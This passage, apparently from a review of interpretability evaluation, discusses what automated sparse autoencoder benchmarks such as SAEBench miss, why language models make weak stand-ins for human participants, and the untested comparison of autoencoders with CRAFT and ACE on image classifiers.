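### What the move to benchmarks left out

Benchmarks let researchers compare hundreds of autoencoders and include simple competing methods, which small studies with people rarely do. Karvonen and colleagues designed SAEBench so that all its tests run automatically and take no more than one to two hours per autoencoder, but they warn that the scores may not capture what researchers learn from examining features by hand. The follow-up to *ConSim* found that the language models that replace human participants have too much prior knowledge. Their success is therefore weak evidence that an explanation would teach a person anything.

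People's predictions of a language model are harder to test than their predictions of a classifier, because a language model can give countless answers. But this doesn't explain why the test is missing for image classifiers, where researchers could compare sparse autoencoders directly with CRAFT and ACE. Adding one autoencoder to all three of Colin and colleagues' scenarios would cost about $150, at $50 each.
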